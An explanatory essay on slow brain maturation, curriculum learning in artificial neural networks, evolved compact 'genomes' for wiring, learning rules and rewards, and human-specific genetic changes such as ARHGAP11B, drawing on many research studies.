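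The experiments on cellular clocks don't show whether the pace of maturation affects learning, because they measured only how cells grow and fire. Iwata and colleagues suggest using their methods to test whether slow maturation affects brain function. The evidence that scientists can shift the critical period is also much stronger than the evidence that its normal timing is best.

The need to save energy might also explain slow growth. A young child's brain uses more than 40 percent of the body's resting energy, compared with nearly 20 percent in an adult, according to *Mitochondria in the Central Nervous System in Health and Disease*. Building synapses over several years might keep daily energy use down. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) found that the energy used per synapse stays roughly constant from birth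 to adulthood, so twice as many synapses use about twice as much energy. Saving energy could therefore explain why children add synapses slowly, but not why they keep so many surplus ones into their twenties. The energy spent on these surplus synapses hints that they are useful, unless evolution had no easy way to remove them sooner.

Another possibility is that complicated tissue takes a long time to build. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that in rodents, transplanted human neurons grew more slowly at first than transplanted chimpanzee neurons but ended up with more complex branches. Both treatments sped up human neurons, so they can't normally be growing as fast as physically possible, but the faster pace may have drawbacks. When Ciceri and colleagues inhibited EZH2 in organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, the neurons became active sooner.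 But the tissue also contained fewer neurons of the kind found in the upper layers of the cortex, and supporting cells called astrocytes appeared too early. Part of the delay may therefore help produce the right mixture of cells, whether or not it helps a child to learn.

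## Does learning in stages help artificial networks?

Researchers can train artificial networks that differ only in the order of their experiences, a comparison they cannot make with children. An early experiment suggested that some learners have to begin with easy material or a limited memory. Most later tests found that an easy-to-hard order makes little difference to what a network ends up learning. This order can still help when training is short, when the data are unreliable, or when the learner cannot at first learn anything from the hardest tasks.

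### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The language had only about two dozen words, but its grammar shared some difficulties with English. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object while others couldn't take one, and a relative clause could separate a noun from its verb. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", the network has to keep track of "boys" to predict "see" rather than "sees".

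The network was recurrent, meaning it used its own earlier activity as input. After each word, it copied the activities of its 70 hidden neurons into a separate layer and combined them with the next word. These copies were its only memory of the sentence so far.

When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed to learn the grammar. It sometimes made a verb agree with a distant subject but not with an adjacent one, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". He then trained it in five stages of 10,000 sentences each. The first stage had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences containing them rose by 25 percentage points at each stage until every sentence had at least one. This time the network learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences.

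Elman saw that this was a poor model of childhood, because children hear complicated sentences from the start. In a second experiment, he used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. In the first stage, he erased the copied activity after every three or four words. The interval grew by one word at each of the next three stages, and in the last stage he erased nothing. The first stage needed 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network performed just as well in the end.

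Elman explained both experiments the same way. A network with a short memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments of long ones, where nouns and verbs are close together. It learns which words are nouns, which are plural and which verbs take objects. These distinctions narrow the search for the rules of longer sentences. Without them, the network settles on a rough solution that mixes everything together and works only some of the time. If Elman was right, a young child's limited memory is useful because it filters out what the child can't yet learn from.

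Starting small can also backfire, as Elman pointed out. Suppose again that food follows a light or a tone, but not both together. If the network sees both cues together only late in training, the earlier examples fit a simpler rule, "food follows either cue". A network usually learns that rule and then can't move from it to the correct one. Easy examples help only if the simpler rule that fits them is a step towards the full rule.

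### A failed replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat the first experiment with a network of the same size and almost the same grammar. Some networks trained only on a set of sentences in which 75 percent had relative clauses. Others started with easier sets and moved up to that one. Both groups made 26 training passes in total. Across six versions of the language, the networks that began with the difficult sentences did better overall, and the staged networks didn't outperform them in any version.

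The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of the previous weight change) | none | 0.9 |
| Output | separate score for each word | probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence, which suits probabilities |
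| Limits on meaning | almost none | in five versions, for example, people can walk only dogs |

The tiny starting weights could explain why Elman's network failed on the full language. Backpropagation multiplies each error by the weights it passes through on the way back. In the earlier two-neuron example, an outgoing weight of 1 led to a change of 0.2 in the incoming weight. With an outgoing weight of 0.001 and the same error, the change would be 0.0002. A network that starts with such small weights learns very slowly at first and can look as if it has stopped. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut argued that earlier researchers may have given up on the full material too soon.

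But Elman's settings don't explain why stages helped his networks. When Rohde and Plaut copied those settings as closely as they could, networks that started with the full language still had a lower error (0.088) than networks trained in stages (0.107). Both results were poor compared with the error of 0.0042 that Rohde and Plaut reached with their own settings.

Rohde and Plaut think a recurrent network doesn't need a teacher to simplify its material, because it learns links between nearby words first and uses them to find longer ones. Meaning helps it find the longer links. If only dogs bark, a clause about barking indicates that the noun before it was a dog. They found one exception, in a language where every sentence had a relative clause and the clause gave no clue about the noun it described. Starting with simpler material in that language reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. They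 consider such long, uninformative gaps untypical of real language.

Their longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), extends the argument to memory. Neither simple sentences nor a limited memory was necessary, and both did more harm as the language became more like English.

That result is convincing for predicting words in small artificial languages, but some other tasks seem to need stages. In *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018), a more advanced recurrent network learned to interpret expressions of increasing complexity. In one version of the language, its accuracy never rose above 26 percent when it saw all levels of difficulty from the start, but reached 100 percent with a slow curriculum. The network generalised badly if difficulty rose too quickly or too slowly.

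A limited memory may also have benefits unrelated to development. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers learned language better when their memory of recent words faded, but became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Elman's idea was that memory should start small and then expand. If a fading memory is useful in itself, a child could benefit from it without any developmental timetable.

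### Why an easy start might help

In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named curriculum learning and gave a mathematical justification for it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, but it can get stuck at a point where every small change increases the error, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Mathematicians sometimes avoid this by first solving a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restoring the detail. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples provide such a smoothed version.

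Suppose the error depends on a single weight, w:

error = w² + 10 × (1 − cos 2πw)

The first term is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, and the second adds ripples. A network that starts at w = 3 is already near the bottom of a ripple, so gradual changes leave it there with an error of about 9. If the first stage of training removes the ripples, w slides down to 0. When the ripples return, w is at the bottom of the deepest one and the error stays at 0.

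The calculation works because removing the ripples doesn't change the best weight. Easy examples sometimes do change it, as with the light and the tone, where they lead the network to the wrong weights.

Bengio and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. They trained it first on passages containing only the 5,000 most common words, then on passages containing only the 10,000 most common, and so on. A model trained on random passages did better at first, but the model trained in stages eventually overtook it.

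### Thousands of orders for the same pictures

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image-recognition networks to find out when the order of training images matters. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably other trained networks classified it. They then tested 180 schedules for gradually adding images to the training. Each schedule could add the easy images first, the hard ones first, or images in random order.

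With so many schedules, some were bound to do well by luck, so Wu and colleagues also repeated ordinary training 540 times and compared the best curricula with the best of those runs. On two standard sets of small pictures, no curriculum was significantly better. On one of the sets, the best average accuracy came from a random order.

One reason may be that networks learn examples in a certain order even when training doesn't impose one. Wu and colleagues recorded when 142 combinations of network design and training method learned each picture. Similar networks learned the pictures in much the same order, even though all the pictures were available from the start. This agrees with Rohde and Plaut's earlier proposal about language.

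Order did matter when training was short. With 17,600 training steps, curricula gave no advantage. Starting with the easy images helped with 1,760 steps, and helped more with 352, or about one pass through the data. But at 352 steps, random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from training on fewer images.

Starting with easy images helped most when some labels were wrong. The researchers scrambled between 20 and 80 percent of the labels, and the easy-first order did better by a large margin every time. A mislabelled image looks difficult, so it comes late in the order. At two of the noise levels, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. The networks benefited from ignoring bad data rather than from learning in stages.

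### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might hear while growing up. Many teams have used curriculum learning, since text is easy to sort from simple to complicated. In the first round, in 2023, 13 teams (about 42 percent) tried it. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that one of their models did well, but most attempts brought no consistent improvement.

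*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that the second round again showed no consistent benefit from ordering text by hand. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach in the third round, but that the best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to do.

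Recent entrants have chosen training material based on the model's progress. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* concludes that this approach affects learning much more than ordering text by hand, though it may be biologically implausible. Results were mixed in the 2025 contest for models trained on 10 million words. "Human-likeness" in the table measures how closely a model matches people on measures such as reading times and the ages at which they learn words.

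| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, a previous winner | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-BERT with an active curriculum | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| AMLM-Hard | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 8.4 |

The active curriculum orders text by its influence on the model's predictions. Here it was associated with a lower score on language tasks and a higher score for human-likeness. The two AMLM models learn by filling in hidden words, and the training hides the words they currently predict least accurately. AMLM-Hard-Decay won its category for language tasks, so the most successful adaptive training in this contest favoured difficult material over easy. Human-likeness scores differed widely between two versions of the same method, which is a reason not to read much into any single score.

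Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4*, announced a fourth round of BabyLM with a new multilingual category. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) describes an experiment with English, Dutch and Chinese that shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of training order. One group of models trained first on text that switches language from word to word, then on text that switches between sentences, and finally on unmixed text. Another group saw the same material shuffled, for the same number of passes. But the learning rate restarted at each stage of the curriculum, so any difference between the groups could come from the restarts, the order or both.

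### Copying what infants see

Newborns have blurred vision, and in 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues tested whether this helps with recognising faces. They trained convolutional networks on sharp faces, blurred faces, or one kind followed by the other. Networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones developed detectors that covered larger areas of the image, and they recognised faces over a wider range of sharpness. The reverse order didn't give the same benefit, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing both kinds of picture.

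The benefit of starting with blurry images may not extend from faces to other objects. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found that networks trained on faces that gradually became sharper could still recognise blurred faces afterwards, but networks trained the same way on objects lost the ability to recognise blurred ones. Early blur alone therefore can't explain why adults are good at recognising blurred objects.

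In 2023, Saber Sheybani and colleagues grouped head-camera videos by the age of the infants wearing the cameras and trained networks on them without labels. The networks did best on later tests when they started with videos from the youngest infants. The researchers attributed this to the slower and simpler scenes that young infants see. Videos from different ages probably differ in many ways at once, but they are still closer to a child's experience than a sorted set of photographs.

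In 2025, Zejin Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, following a timetable based on measurements of human vision. They called this a developmental visual diet. The networks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, and performed better on distorted images. These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who left the pictures unchanged and varied only when the network saw each one. Blurring a picture removes information, so it can stop a network from relying on fine texture.

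### Schedules in large models

Companies that train large language models do use stages, but they rarely move from easy text to hard text. Wu and colleagues cite GPT-3, an early large model, as an example of curriculum learning in practice, but they are referring to its mixture of sources, which used some kinds of text more heavily than others. That mixture was fixed, so it didn't set an order for the text.

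Developers of newer language models often change the mix of training text near the end of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, an open model, first on mostly ordinary web text, then on a smaller collection with more mathematics and other carefully selected material. The learning rate falls during this last stage. Good text is scarce, and saving it for the end keeps later training on poorer text from overwriting what the model learned from it.

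During training, developers also lengthen the passages a model can take in at once. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly on passages of about 4,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then extended this to 32,000 and then 128,000. The winning BabyLM design, GPT-BERT, does the same on a small scale, using 128 tokens for the first 60 percent of training, 256 for the next 20 percent and 512 for the rest.

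Training on short passages before long ones looks like Elman's growing memory, but its main purpose is to save computing power. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so a passage 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. The practice shows that a model can learn most of what it needs from short passages, but not that starting with long ones would have produced a worse model.

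The clearest case for choosing tasks by difficulty comes from reinforcement learning. In a common method, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training encourages the answers that score above the average for that problem. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, no answer is above average and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is:

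1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Some reinforcement learning methods train a language model by comparing its attempts at the same problem, so the model learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail. In eight attempts, the chance of this is 99 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 8 percent for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, therefore discards problems on which all the attempts succeed or all fail. As the model improves, some problems become too easy and others come within reach, so the curriculum follows the model's progress.

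### Learners that can't shuffle their experience

Most of these experiments compare an ordered curriculum with shuffled data, which mixes easy and hard examples throughout training. A child experiences events in sequence and can't sample at random from everything it will meet before the age of ten. So the finding that an ordered curriculum is no better than shuffling doesn't show whether some orders are better than others for a learner that can't shuffle. Ordinary networks do badly without shuffling, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones.

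Children also resemble the networks that benefited from a curriculum in Wu and colleagues' tests, because they experience each event once and much of what they hear is misleading, such as the word "ball" when they are looking at a dog. But those networks relied on difficulty scores from other networks that had already learned the task. Storing an order for 50,000 images would take about 89 kilobytes, and a genome can't rank scenes that nobody has seen. A rule that vision starts blurred or memory starts short needs only a few numbers, and it works for any scene or sentence. Any curriculum that evolved is more likely to be a rule of this kind than a ranking of examples.

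A child also influences its own experience by choosing where to look, what to pick up and whom to follow. Starting to crawl a month early changes what an infant sees as well as the order in which it sees things, and what it sees also depends on what it has already learned. The BabyLM contest took a small step in this direction in 2025, when a new category let models learn from a larger model's reactions to their own writing. Charpentier and colleagues report that this isn't yet as effective as training on human text. A closer test would give a simulated infant a body and a choice of what to explore, then vary only the age at which it can see clearly or move around.

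Backpropagation may also make the order of training look less important than it is for brains. A network that predicts the next word receives the right answer every time, so even a sentence far beyond its ability provides some guidance. An animal that learns from a broadcast reward gets no such guidance from a task it always fails. The more the brain depends on trial and error, the more it should matter that easier tasks come first.

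## What do simulated genomes with few bits end up encoding?

Researchers can imitate the genomic bottleneck with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an artificial network starts from a short inherited specification and learns or performs a task, as an animal does during its life. The outer loop simulates evolution by changing the specification to improve the network's performance. After many rounds, the researchers can examine what the specification contains.

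These experiments have produced compact wiring, learning rules and rewards. But in nearly all of them, the researchers chose beforehand which of these the outer loop could change, so the results are better evidence of what fits in a small genome than of what evolved in real ones.

### Wiring from labels

Shuvaev and colleagues used the outer loop to find starting weights that would let a network recognise handwritten digits before any training, and that a much smaller "genomic network" could generate.

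Every neuron in the main network has a ten-bit label. For a neuron that receives one pixel of the image, five bits give the pixel's column and five give its row. The labels of the 800 hidden neurons are just numbers from 1 to 800. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the main network. The labels loosely imitate the surface molecules that help real neurons find their partners.

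The two networks improve together over 500 rounds:

1. The main network trains on 10,000 images by backpropagation.
2. The genomic network trains to predict the resulting weights from the labels. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities.
3. The predicted weights replace the main network's weights, and the next round begins.

The first layer of the main network has 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights. A genomic network with 951 parameters generates all of them, which is a 660-fold compression. The output layer has only 8,000 weights but needs a genomic network of the same size, so the compression for the entire main network is 322-fold.

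The table shows the share of test images that the main network classified correctly before any further training. A network with random weights would classify about 10 percent correctly.

| Task | Compression | Before training | Fully trained, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
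| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well at the start as an uncompressed network did after training. Scores did not drop much until compression reached about 3,500-fold. A network that controlled a simulated running animal also performed close to its final level from the start, but with only 4.9-fold compression.

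Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy on the digits to 10 percent, so their arrangement matters as well as their range. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Part of the benefit of good initial weights may therefore require hardly any information.

Compression sometimes helped with new tasks. A network that started with the weights for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, but the weights for colour pictures helped with photographs of house numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, and the uncompressed version took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because those layers were specific to the original pictures.

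Uncompressed networks controlling the running animal often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding along on its back, while compressed networks made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50 percent, the compressed networks adapted much faster. A small genome may therefore favour simple solutions that work in more than one environment. But on the original colour pictures, compression gave the network a head start and did not make it learn any faster after that.

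Step 2 copies what the main network learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the procedure as a model of evolution, but they argue that natural selection could reach a similar result more slowly by favouring individuals born closer to the right behaviour.

The compression is also far below the 600,000-fold or more needed to fit a full list of the human brain's connections into the genome. Larger networks might compress further, because the smallest possible genomic network grows very slowly with the size of the brain. Labels for 100 billion neurons would need only 37 bits each instead of 10. But that minimum size is what it takes to tell the neurons apart, and nobody knows how much larger the genomic network would have to be to wire a useful cortex.

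### Wiring from patterns of gene activity

*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) used a more biological encoding. Each neuron has an activity level for each of a few genes, and a shared table gives how strongly each pair of genes interacts. If one neuron has gene A at level 3, another has gene B at level 0.5, and the interaction between A and B is 0.2, that pair adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the weight between the neurons. The total weight is the sum over all pairs. Backpropagation adjusts the gene levels and the interaction table, not the weights directly.

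This first version saved little space because it listed the gene levels of every neuron separately. A one-layer network for handwritten digits needed nine genes to match the 93 percent accuracy of ordinary training, and with nine genes the specification had 90 percent as many parameters as the network.

In a second version, each gene is most active at one point in a sheet of neurons and fades with distance, much as the growth factor FGF8 does in the developing cortex. Three numbers describe a gene's activity across the whole sheet, however many neurons it contains. A two-layer network encoded this way got more than 80 percent of the digits right using roughly 150 numbers, about one four-thousandth of the usual parameters. Barabási and colleagues note that the genomic network of Shuvaev and colleagues reached 79 percent with about a quarter as much compression.

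For the two-layer network, a non-biological method did about as well as the gene patterns with the same number of learned parameters. It builds the weights by mixing random patterns and learns only the proportions. Handwritten digits are evidently so easy to recognize that many short descriptions of the weights are enough, so success on them can't show that gene gradients are an especially good way to store wiring.

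The gene patterns had an advantage when the task changed. In an early version of the paper, *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021), networks learned to recognise clothes, then had to learn digits without changing their first layer. Ordinary networks got less than 70 percent right, while those built from gene patterns got 80 to 90 percent. Even untrained gene patterns did better than the ordinary networks, so some of the advantage comes from giving neighbouring neurons similar connections. In the other experiment, where transfer from digits to clothes failed, the entire network could retrain and the comparison was with a random start, so the two results are compatible.

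### Thirty-five bits for a learning rule

In *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990), the genome specified only how connection weights should change, not the wiring. Every network had a single layer and started with random weights. The rule for changing a weight could use four pieces of information: the input activity a, the output activity o, the correct answer t and the current weight w. The change was a weighted sum of these four and their six pairwise products, multiplied by an overall scale. Each of the ten coefficients took three bits and the scale took five, for a total of 35 bits.

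A run began with 40 random genomes. Each rule had ten passes through the examples to learn each of about 20 simple tasks, and the genomes whose rules did best had the most offspring. There are about 34 billion possible genomes of 35 bits, and a run of 1,000 generations could test at most 40,000 of them. In about a fifth of the runs, the search still found the delta rule:

Δw = η × a × (t − o)

Backpropagation uses this rule for outgoing weights. In one run, the search produced −2 × (2ao − 2at), which simplifies to 4a(t − o). Several other runs ended with close variants.

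The number of tasks determined what kind of rule evolved. Rules that evolved with 20 tasks scored 92.3 percent on those tasks and 91.9 percent on ten new ones, where chance is 50 percent. Rules that evolved with a single task scored 89.7 percent on it but only 53 percent on new ones. Chalmers suggests that these specialised rules are better described as a programme for developing an innate ability than as a way of learning. Evolving rules that worked generally took about ten tasks.

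The genome had the same 35 bits in every run, but it encoded knowledge about one task when the environment stayed constant and a general way to learn when the environment varied. The size of a genome is therefore a poor guide to what it encodes unless we also know how much the environment varied while the genome evolved.

Chalmers knew in advance, however, that a formula of this type could express the delta rule. He warned that evolving backpropagation would require either a much more complex genome or one designed specifically to allow it. The correct answers were also supplied from outside, so the genome didn't have to specify any goal.

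Later searches used larger families of rules. In 2020, Basile Confavreux and colleagues recovered Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule with an extra term that stops the weights from growing without limit. In *Memory by a thousand rules* (2025), they searched for combinations of rules for four types of synapse that would keep a network of spiking neurons stable. They found many, and a lot of these also gave the network a memory for familiar inputs. If so many rules give similar results, we can't tell which ones the brain uses from its abilities alone.

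Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much larger search in *Nature* in 2025. Their learning rule is a neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the agent to learn. They improved it using the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games. It outperformed the best hand-designed methods on those games and also did well on games not used in the search. Adding more varied environments to the search made the rule more general, as it did for Chalmers. But nothing forced this rule to be short, and the agents still used backpropagation to learn their targets.

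### Rewards that differ from success

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which agents looked for plants and tried to avoid carnivores. Each agent had two small networks. The action network chose the agent's movements and changed through learning. The evaluation network rated the current situation, and its weights stayed fixed during the agent's life. If a move led to a situation with a higher rating, the agent became more likely to repeat that move. Agents passed on the starting weights of both networks to their offspring, with occasional mutations.

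The evaluation network is an inherited reward, and no programmer chose what it rewards. Ackley and Littman examined the mutations that survived in a long-lived population. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes for evaluating plants, which suggests that agents learned to approach food because they had inherited a liking for it. Later, selection preserved the genes for actions towards plants more strongly, so the small genome seems to have come to rely on wiring that made the approach innate.

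The original experiment had little statistical analysis and no published code. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt it and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the two networks with short lists of if-then rules that agents could adjust through learning. The table gives the average number of steps before the population died out or the run ended.

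| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and inheritance | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Inheritance only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | not tested |

With neural networks, agents that both inherited and learned survived only about 60 steps longer than agents that only learned, and inheritance without learning made survival worse. The runs may have been too short for selection to have much effect. Switching from networks to lists of rules added about 200 steps, so the form of the agent's "brain", which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo chose, mattered more than what the agents inherited. Inheritance covered both actions and evaluations, so we can't tell from these figures how much an inherited reward helps by itself.

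In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied the reward alone. They kept the agents' learning method fixed and searched for the reward that led to the greatest fitness. In one experiment, fitness depended only on how often the agent ate, and the food was in boxes. The best rewards favoured opening boxes as well as eating, even when the boxes held no food during the first half of the agent's life, so the agent spent that time practising a skill that would be useful later.

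In another experiment, the best reward encouraged the agent to do things it hadn't done recently, although novelty didn't directly contribute to fitness. Such extra rewards help because the learner has limited time and ability. A perfect learner would do just as well with fitness itself as the reward. Evolution could therefore have made animals curious and playful even if only food and offspring contribute directly to fitness, and animals would then have more innate rewards than survival needs.

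### Starting points that make learning faster

The outer loop can search for weights that let a network learn new tasks quickly, rather than weights that already perform a task. This is a form of meta-learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review, explains that training a network on many different tasks gives it a "prior", a set of expectations about what new tasks will be like.

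Barabási and colleagues tested networks on letters from many alphabets. A network saw one example each of five unfamiliar characters, updated its weights twice, and then had to tell new examples of those characters apart. An outer training loop adjusted the gene patterns to improve the network's performance after those two updates.

| Starting weights | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, uncompressed | 89.5% |
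| Gene levels for each neuron, 10-fold compression | 90.5% |
| Gene levels for each neuron, 25-fold compression | 89.3% |
| Spatial gene patterns, 500-fold compression | 86.1% |
| Spatial gene patterns, 1,000-fold compression | 83.2% |

The ordinary network peaked earlier than the compressed ones and, unlike them, then got worse as it overfitted the training characters. A thousandth of the parameters was enough to keep most of the ability to learn from one example.

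In 2025, Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths applied meta-learning to language. They generated many artificial languages from a short formal description of which patterns are likely in a language. The outer loop then searched for starting weights that let a network learn any of these languages quickly. Starting from these weights, the network learned new artificial languages from only a few examples. It also learned English from speech addressed to children slightly better than a network that started with random weights.

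This supports the idea that a modest amount of prior knowledge can improve sample efficiency. But the knowledge ended up stored as a starting weight for every connection, and a human genome is too small to hold that many weights. The original description was short, so a compact version may exist. To apply the result to the brain, someone would need to combine it with a compression method such as gene patterns.

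### The search finds what it is allowed to change

Each experiment stored the kind of content for which its designers had made room:

| Experiment | The search could change | The researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Starting weights | Layout, backpropagation, correct answers or game scores |
| Barabási and colleagues | Starting weights and, for the alphabets, learning rates | Layout, backpropagation, correct answers |
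| Chalmers | Learning rule | Layout, random starting weights, correct answers |
| Oh and colleagues | Learning rule | Layout, backpropagation, game scores |
| Ackley and Littman | Starting weights and rewards | Layout, learning rule |
| Singh and colleagues | Rewards | Learning method, definition of fitness |
| McCoy and Griffiths | Starting weights | Layout, backpropagation, artificial languages |

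No search in the table could change the timing of development, and none designed the network's layout from scratch. Anything in the right-hand column didn't count towards the size of the genome. For example, the convolutional layout of the network for colour pictures contains useful knowledge about images that the 92-fold compression figure doesn't include.

A fairer test would charge for everything. Shuvaev and colleagues describe their goal as making the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

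error before training + γ × size of the genome

Here γ sets how much error to accept in order to shorten the genome. The same formula could cover learning rules, rewards and schedules if the error were measured over a whole lifetime instead of only at its start. The outer loop would then have to allocate the next hundred bits to either wiring or a reward, depending on which reduced the error more.

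Learning rules would probably be among the first things a small genome encodes, because they take so few bits. The genomic networks for handwritten digits have 1,973 parameters, which take about 63,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is 1,800 times as many bits as Chalmers' genome uses to encode a learning rule, and the delta rule needs no extra bits for a larger layer. The comparison is rough, since Chalmers' tasks were far easier and the parameters could probably be stored in fewer bits.

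Inherited wiring is worth the extra bits when mistakes early in life are dangerous. In a simple model from Shuvaev and colleagues, an animal's chance of surviving each step is 1 − α × (1 − c), where c is the share of its decisions that are correct and α is the danger of a mistake. Suppose α is 0.1. One animal has good inherited wiring but can't learn, so it is right 94 percent of the time throughout its life. Another learns, and is right 10 percent of the time for its first ten steps and 98 percent after that.

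| Age at first reproduction | Inherited wiring survives | Learner survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 55% | 33% |
| 300 steps | 16% | 22% |

Reproducing early favours the animal with inherited wiring. The learner does better if it reproduces late, and it would also benefit from parents who protect their young, because its early mistakes would be less dangerous. An animal with good wiring and the ability to learn would do better than either one, if its genome had room for both.

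Few experiments seem to make all the candidates compete in this way. Chalmers suggested in 1990 that a genome could encode a network's layout, some of its weights and its learning rule together, but Shuvaev and colleagues still listed the joint search for wiring and learning rules as future work in 2024. A full comparison would also need to include rewards and developmental timing, and to vary the number of tasks, the length of life and how dangerous mistakes are, since each of these can change what is worth inheriting.

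## What do the known human-specific genetic changes do?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago. Since then, the human line has gained language and a brain roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Researchers restricted what could change in the simulated genomes, but evolution had no such restriction. The genetic changes on the human line therefore give some idea of which parts of the brain's specification were worth altering. They don't show everything the genome specifies, since a drive that people share with mice could take up a lot of DNA without appearing among them.

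Marblestone told Patel that a tiny number of genes separate people from chimpanzees. He thinks these genes mostly produce more of the cortex that a mouse already has, and perhaps also adjust its rewards. More of the same tissue is a fifth possibility, alongside learning rules, architecture, rewards and timing.

### Kinds of change and ways to test them

A mutation can duplicate a gene, leaving a spare copy that can change while the original keeps working. It can also alter a gene's regulatory DNA or the protein the gene encodes.

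Biologists disagree about which kind of genetic change matters most for the brain. *Keeping the balance* counts 856 genes with changes specific to humans, 71 of them related to the nervous system, but notes that the protein-coding parts of brain genes are generally similar in humans and other primates. This similarity suggests that changes in regulatory DNA matter more. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* argues that duplications had a larger role, since each ape lineage has hundreds of its own. But if every ape lineage has hundreds, their number alone can't explain what is unusual about humans.

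To find out what a human gene does, researchers can add it to an animal that lacks it. The quickest method is to inject DNA into the brain of a mouse or ferret embryo in the womb and use electric pulses to move the DNA into the cells. This often makes the cells produce far more of the protein than a human brain would. Breeding or engineering whole animals with the gene takes longer but can give more natural amounts of the protein.

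Researchers can also remove a gene from human cells. They can use organoids to compare human and chimpanzee tissue directly, but organoids don't reach the later stages of development, and stress in the dish seems to disturb how their cells specialise. Human neurons transplanted into a mouse can mature for more than a year and connect with its working brain.

### Genes that add neurons

Neurons come from dividing cells called progenitors. According to *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator*, most cortical neurons come from a class called basal progenitors. About 90 percent of basal progenitors in mice divide relatively little, while half of those in primates are basal radial glia, which multiply much more.

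One extra round of division, in which every progenitor becomes two, would double the final number of neurons. Tripling the number would take log₂(3), or about 1.6, extra rounds. A genetic change that lets progenitors keep dividing can therefore greatly enlarge the cortex without any new instructions about what the neurons should do.

The best-studied change of this kind is the gene ARHGAP11B. It arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of another gene (Heide and Huttner, 2020, *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*). Later, a single base changed from C to G, which made cells cut an extra 55 bases out of the gene's RNA. Because cells read RNA three bases at a time and 55 isn't a multiple of three, the cut changed how they read everything after it. The resulting protein ends in a sequence of 47 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that only humans have.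 It works in the mitochondria, where it changes how progenitors use the nutrient glutamine and helps them multiply (*Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*).

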